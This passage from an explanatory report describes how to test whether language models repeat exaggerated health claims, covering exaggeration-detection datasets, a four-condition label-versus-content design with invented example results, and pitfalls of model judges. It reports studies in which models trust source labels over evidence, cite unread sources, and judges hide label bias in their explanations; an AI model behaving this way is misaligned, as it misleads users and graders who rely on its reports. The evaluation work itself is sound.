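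A search system should never label a page from the page's own text. It can look up a supposed paper in PubMed or on the journal's website. It should also tell the model which labels come from such a check, so that the model gives them more weight than claims in the page's text.

Some false signs of authority would pass the check. A journal that publishes almost anything for a fee would still be correctly labeled a journal, and Hwang and colleagues warn that a hacker could take over a reliable account and spread false claims before anyone lowers its rating. An accurate label doesn't reveal the bad content in these cases, so only a model that examines the claim itself has a chance of detecting the problem.

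## How to test whether a model resists exaggerated retellings

A model may repeat the nurses' paper rather than the press release because it detected that the press release's "may cut" goes beyond the data, or just because it favours anything labelled as a paper. An ordinary test can't separate these explanations, because the paper is usually also the more accurate text. The two behaviours lead to different answers when a press release is careful or a paper contains spin, and both cases are common, so a useful test must vary the label and the wording separately.

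### Tools for detecting exaggeration

Some of the material for such a test already exists. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, used the Cardiff team's ratings to build a test set of press releases paired with the abstracts of the papers they announced, and merged the team's scale into four levels of claim strength.

| Level | Type of claim | Coffee example |
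|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relation | Coffee drinkers had no lower rate of heart disease |
| 1 | Correlation | Coffee was associated with a lower rate |
| 2 | Conditional cause | Coffee may cut the risk |
| 3 | Cause | Coffee cuts the risk |

A release exaggerates if its main finding is at a higher level than the abstract's, and downplays if it is at a lower one. In the 663 pairs, 144 releases exaggerated, 113 downplayed and 406 matched the abstract. This scale, like the Cardiff team's, misses a change from "nurses" to "people".

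Their detection method, MT-PET, takes what scientists claim and what reporters claim, then predicts the missing word in a sentence about the reporters' claims. Words such as "mistaken" indicate exaggeration, and words such as "preliminary" indicate downplaying. Because the researchers had set aside only 100 labelled pairs for training, they also trained MT-PET on a second task, grading the strength of single sentences. PET, the older method it builds on, is trained on one task at a time.

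| Task | Ordinary training | PET | MT-PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two sentences directly | 29 | 39 | 47 |
| Grade each sentence, then compare (200 graded examples) | 49 | 57 | 57 |
| Grade each sentence, then compare (4,500 graded examples) | 59 | 60 | 61 |

The scores are macro F1, which measures how well a program finds the cases of each verdict without false alarms, and counts the three verdicts equally. A perfect program would score 100, and one that always answered "same" would score about 25. Grading the sentences separately worked better, though the test favours this approach because the correct verdicts come from such grades.

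The programs had the most trouble with direct causal claims (such as the news story's "cuts"), especially in telling them from hedged ones (such as the coffee release's "may cut"). However, MT-PET runs on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Later datasets cover more kinds of distortion. Wührl and colleagues had people label findings for certainty, generality and sensationalism as well as causality. On causality, certainty and generality, small models trained for the purpose scored up to 59, while prompted general models reached at most 46. Those general models are long out of date, but the labels remain a problem because the people who made them often disagreed. Their agreement was about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a model that departs from the labels isn't necessarily wrong.

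Other tests assess what models write. The 2024 paper *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* had models write headlines for 1,000 abstracts containing spurious correlations, once as a journalist and once as a senior researcher. People then sorted the headlines into types much like the four levels above. This tests whether a model exaggerates on its own, but not whether it resists someone else's exaggeration.

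In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and required an exact quotation from a medical guideline for every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied one for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37%. Much of the missing support was in sections the model had read but not quoted. More serious faults were less common. Of the 645 claims with quotations, 54 (8%) made a recommendation stronger, widened the patient group or presented a correlation as a cause.

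No benchmark seems to give a model both a paper and an exaggerated digest of it, then check which version the model repeats. Seven searches of arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers, found none, although one may exist in a medical journal or inside a company. The SMeL Test and *Synthetic Web* come close, but they use false facts, which are easier to notice than a verb that overstates a finding.

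### Four conditions

A developer could build such a test by varying whether the text is faithful or exaggerated and whether it is labeled as a paper or a press release. For the coffee study, the faithful text could be "Among 5,000 nurses, coffee drinkers had a lower rate of heart disease", and the exaggerated one could be "Coffee cuts people's risk of heart disease". Each text appears once under each label, which gives four conditions.

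To let the model check the text, every condition also includes the same short record of the study. The record shows that researchers observed 5,000 nurses without assigning anyone to drink coffee, and it includes the hazard ratio and its interval. The user asks what the study found, and the model can either accept the text's account or correct it.

Suppose that two models each take the test with 100 findings. These results are invented.

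| Text | Label | Model A accepts | Model B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Paper | 96% | 94% |
| Exaggerated | Paper | 88% | 18% |
| Faithful | Press release | 30% | 90% |
| Exaggerated | Press release | 22% | 10% |

Two subtractions summarise the table:

label effect = average acceptance of "papers" − average acceptance of "press releases"

content effect = average acceptance of faithful texts − average acceptance of exaggerated texts

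For model A, the label effect is 92 − 26 = 66 points and the content effect is 63 − 55 = 8 points, so it follows labels. Model B follows content, with a label effect of 56 − 50 = 6 points and a content effect of 92 − 14 = 78 points. With 100 findings, chance alone could produce a label effect of about 6 points, so model B may not be using the labels at all.

A test with only faithful papers and exaggerated releases, the first and last rows, would show little of this difference, because model A would make the right decision 87% of the time and model B 92%. Over all four conditions, model A is right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and model B 89%.

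A label effect is a fault in this test only because the model can check the text against the study record. Without such evidence, trusting a paper more than a press release is sensible. A developer could rerun the test without the record to see whether the model then relies more on labels.

The next step is to show the faithful and exaggerated texts together, as a real search might. In their name-swapping experiment, Song and colleagues showed the models both arrangements of the names, each in both orders. Using the same design here takes four runs per pair, and a model gains nothing by always preferring the text it sees first.

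Balancing labels and wording matters even more if developers train on the test. In another of Song and colleagues' experiments, an invented shop's name accompanied the better product in 80% of the training examples. The models then chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when two products were equally good. When the name accompanied the better product in half of the examples, they chose it about half the time. Training on mostly faithful papers and exaggerated releases could likewise teach a model to favor text because it is labeled "paper".

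Each exaggerated text should also differ from the faithful one in only one respect, so that a failure shows what the model missed. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system that writes systematic reviews, has a list of 12 warning patterns that would help here, including causal verbs for non-randomised data, claims about people outside the study, and long-term conclusions from a short follow-up. One coffee text could change only "was associated with" to "cuts", and another only "nurses" to "people". The texts should otherwise match in length and tone, or a model could pass by rejecting any text with an excited tone.

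### What to measure

Acceptance rates show what a model trusts, but not whether it gives the user a good answer. Four further measures would cover most of the ways an answer can go wrong.

One test measures how many important qualifiers an answer keeps. For each finding, people list the details an answer needs to include. For a study of coffee and heart disease, the list might say that the study found an association, that the participants were nurses, that the uncertainty interval ran from a 3% to a 20% lower rate, and that this was one study. "One study found a 12% lower rate of heart disease in coffee drinkers" keeps the first and last of these. The list should contain only details that could change a reader's mind, or a model could score best by copying out the methods section. The test should also count findings that the model weakens, because a model could avoid exaggeration by hedging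 everything.

**Papers opened before they are cited.** This is the share of cited papers that the model opened first, according to the system's log. If an answer cites five papers and the model had opened three of them, it scores 60%. *DUET* (2026) includes an example rule for agents, "Never cite a source you did not successfully read", and this measure shows how often an agent obeys it. The log should distinguish full texts from abstracts. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that the model used the papers. Al Kalbani and colleagues describe a study by van Dort and Heuss, which found that whether a model attaches a citation is separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. Changing a number in one of the documents, as in the earlier attribution test, would help to show which one the model used.

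In the invented results, model A wrongly rejects 70% of faithful press releases, and model B wrongly rejects 10%. Without this measure, a model could look careful by rejecting every press release.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source supported its estimate with either valid statistics or impossible ones, such as an interval far too narrow for the sample size. When asked to review a single claim, the models often spotted the impossible statistics, but they also criticised every valid claim. When they had to combine all four sources, the impossible statistics swayed them nearly as much as valid ones.

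A prompt listing the exact checks to make had mixed effects. Pradhan and Goley measured trust on a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the source in question. Claude Opus 4.5's trust fell by 0.39 for impossible statistics, but also by 0.18 for valid ones. They conclude that no prompt made any model selective. That seems slightly too strong for GPT-5.4, whose trust fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones. A test that reported only the drop for impossible statistics would have made Claude look better than GPT-5.4 and missed Claude's larger loss of trust in valid ones.

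**Correct choice of a review.** The search results for this measure include the nurses' paper and the review that pooled four studies and found a hazard ratio of 0.97. The user asks either "What did the nurses' study find?", which the model should answer from the paper, or "Does coffee protect the heart?", which it should answer from the review. The model should score only if it gets both right, because otherwise a model that always chose the review would get half marks. In some cases, the review should be out of date or about a different question, so that a model can't score well by trusting anything labelled "review".

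### Judges with the same weaknesses

Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so developers usually have another language model grade them. The grading model may have the same faults that the test is supposed to find.

A model used as a judge may be swayed by labels. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), such models favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and ranked answers labelled as a model's lower still. Their explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so reading them wouldn't reveal the problem. Letting the judge inspect the evidence doesn't always help either. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges confirmed that a database transfer had moved all 200 rows, but the one that had also received a false warning from an "expert" still marked the transfer as failed.

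A judge may also mark an answer down for careful wording, such as keeping the word "may". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) finds that most of the models it tested were biased against answers with markers of certainty or uncertainty, and more strongly against those that expressed uncertainty.

The developer should therefore hide the source labels from the judge and give it one claim at a time with the study record. Checking claims separately can work well even when the judge is the same model that made the mistake. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), models overstated how closely published papers matched a research question, but recognised most of these errors when they checked the papers one by one. A program can do the grading that needs no judgment, such as checking whether an answer contains the word "nurses" or whether a page appears in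 the log.

People should also grade a sample, to check how far the judge can be trusted. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with two of the researchers on 70 cases and found high agreement (0.81 and 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But judges can differ widely on a looser question. In *K-Bench* (2026), three model judges assessed 1,602 runs by scientific agents. At least one judge reported overclaiming in 54% of the runs, but all three reported it in only 13%. The human graders shouldn't see source labels either, since *Label Over Logic?* (2026) finds that these labels swayed people's judgments of arguments more than they swayed models'.

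### Studies the model already knows

The Cardiff team's press releases date from 2011 to 2015, and Wright and Augenstein put their labelled pairs online in 2021. A current model's training data may therefore include the papers, the news stories and even the correct verdicts. The model could then pass from memory, or fail because many old headlines in that data repeated the exaggerated claim.

Recent studies are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tests agents on biomedical studies published after the models' training data ends. A test of exaggeration could do the same with new papers and their press releases, but it would need fresh studies for each generation of models. Invented studies don't go out of date, but a model can't use what it learned in training to judge an invented drug, as it could with a cohort study of coffee. A developer could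 use both kinds of study, and first ask the model about each real one without providing any documents. If the model can already give the result, that study belongs in a separate group.

### When the paper exaggerates

The test also needs a standard of accuracy, and the paper's own wording is not always a reliable one. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a program to classify the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts and found a causal claim in 31% of them. If the nurses' abstract had concluded that coffee "reduces" heart disease, a test based on its wording would score a model higher for repeating the mistake than for correcting it.

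Taking the standard from another section of the paper helps only a little. Thelwall found that the main claim was often weakest in the discussion, but the weakest wording isn't always the most accurate. It would be better for two people to read the methods and results, without seeing the abstract's conclusion or the press release, and write down the strongest claim that the data support. Their sentence becomes the standard for every text in the test. Any abstracts they find that exaggerate the findings are ideal for the condition in which an exaggerated text is labelled as a paper, because the label is true.

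Software could help find them. *RIGOURATE* compares claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with evidence from the rest of the paper, and scores each from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). In one example, the claim that researchers "formally prove" a result scored 0.85 because they had only observed it in experiments, while a version beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The tool was trained on machine-learning papers, and two people checked its training scores on only 30 claims, so it would need further checks before anyone used it on medical claims.

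The right standard depends on what the user asked for. Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries by whether they matched their source, and by that standard a summary of a spun abstract should report what its authors concluded. But someone who asks whether coffee protects the heart needs to know what the data support. The test should include both kinds of request and score them separately. The best answer to a request for a summary might be "The authors conclude that coffee reduces heart disease, but their study could show only an association".
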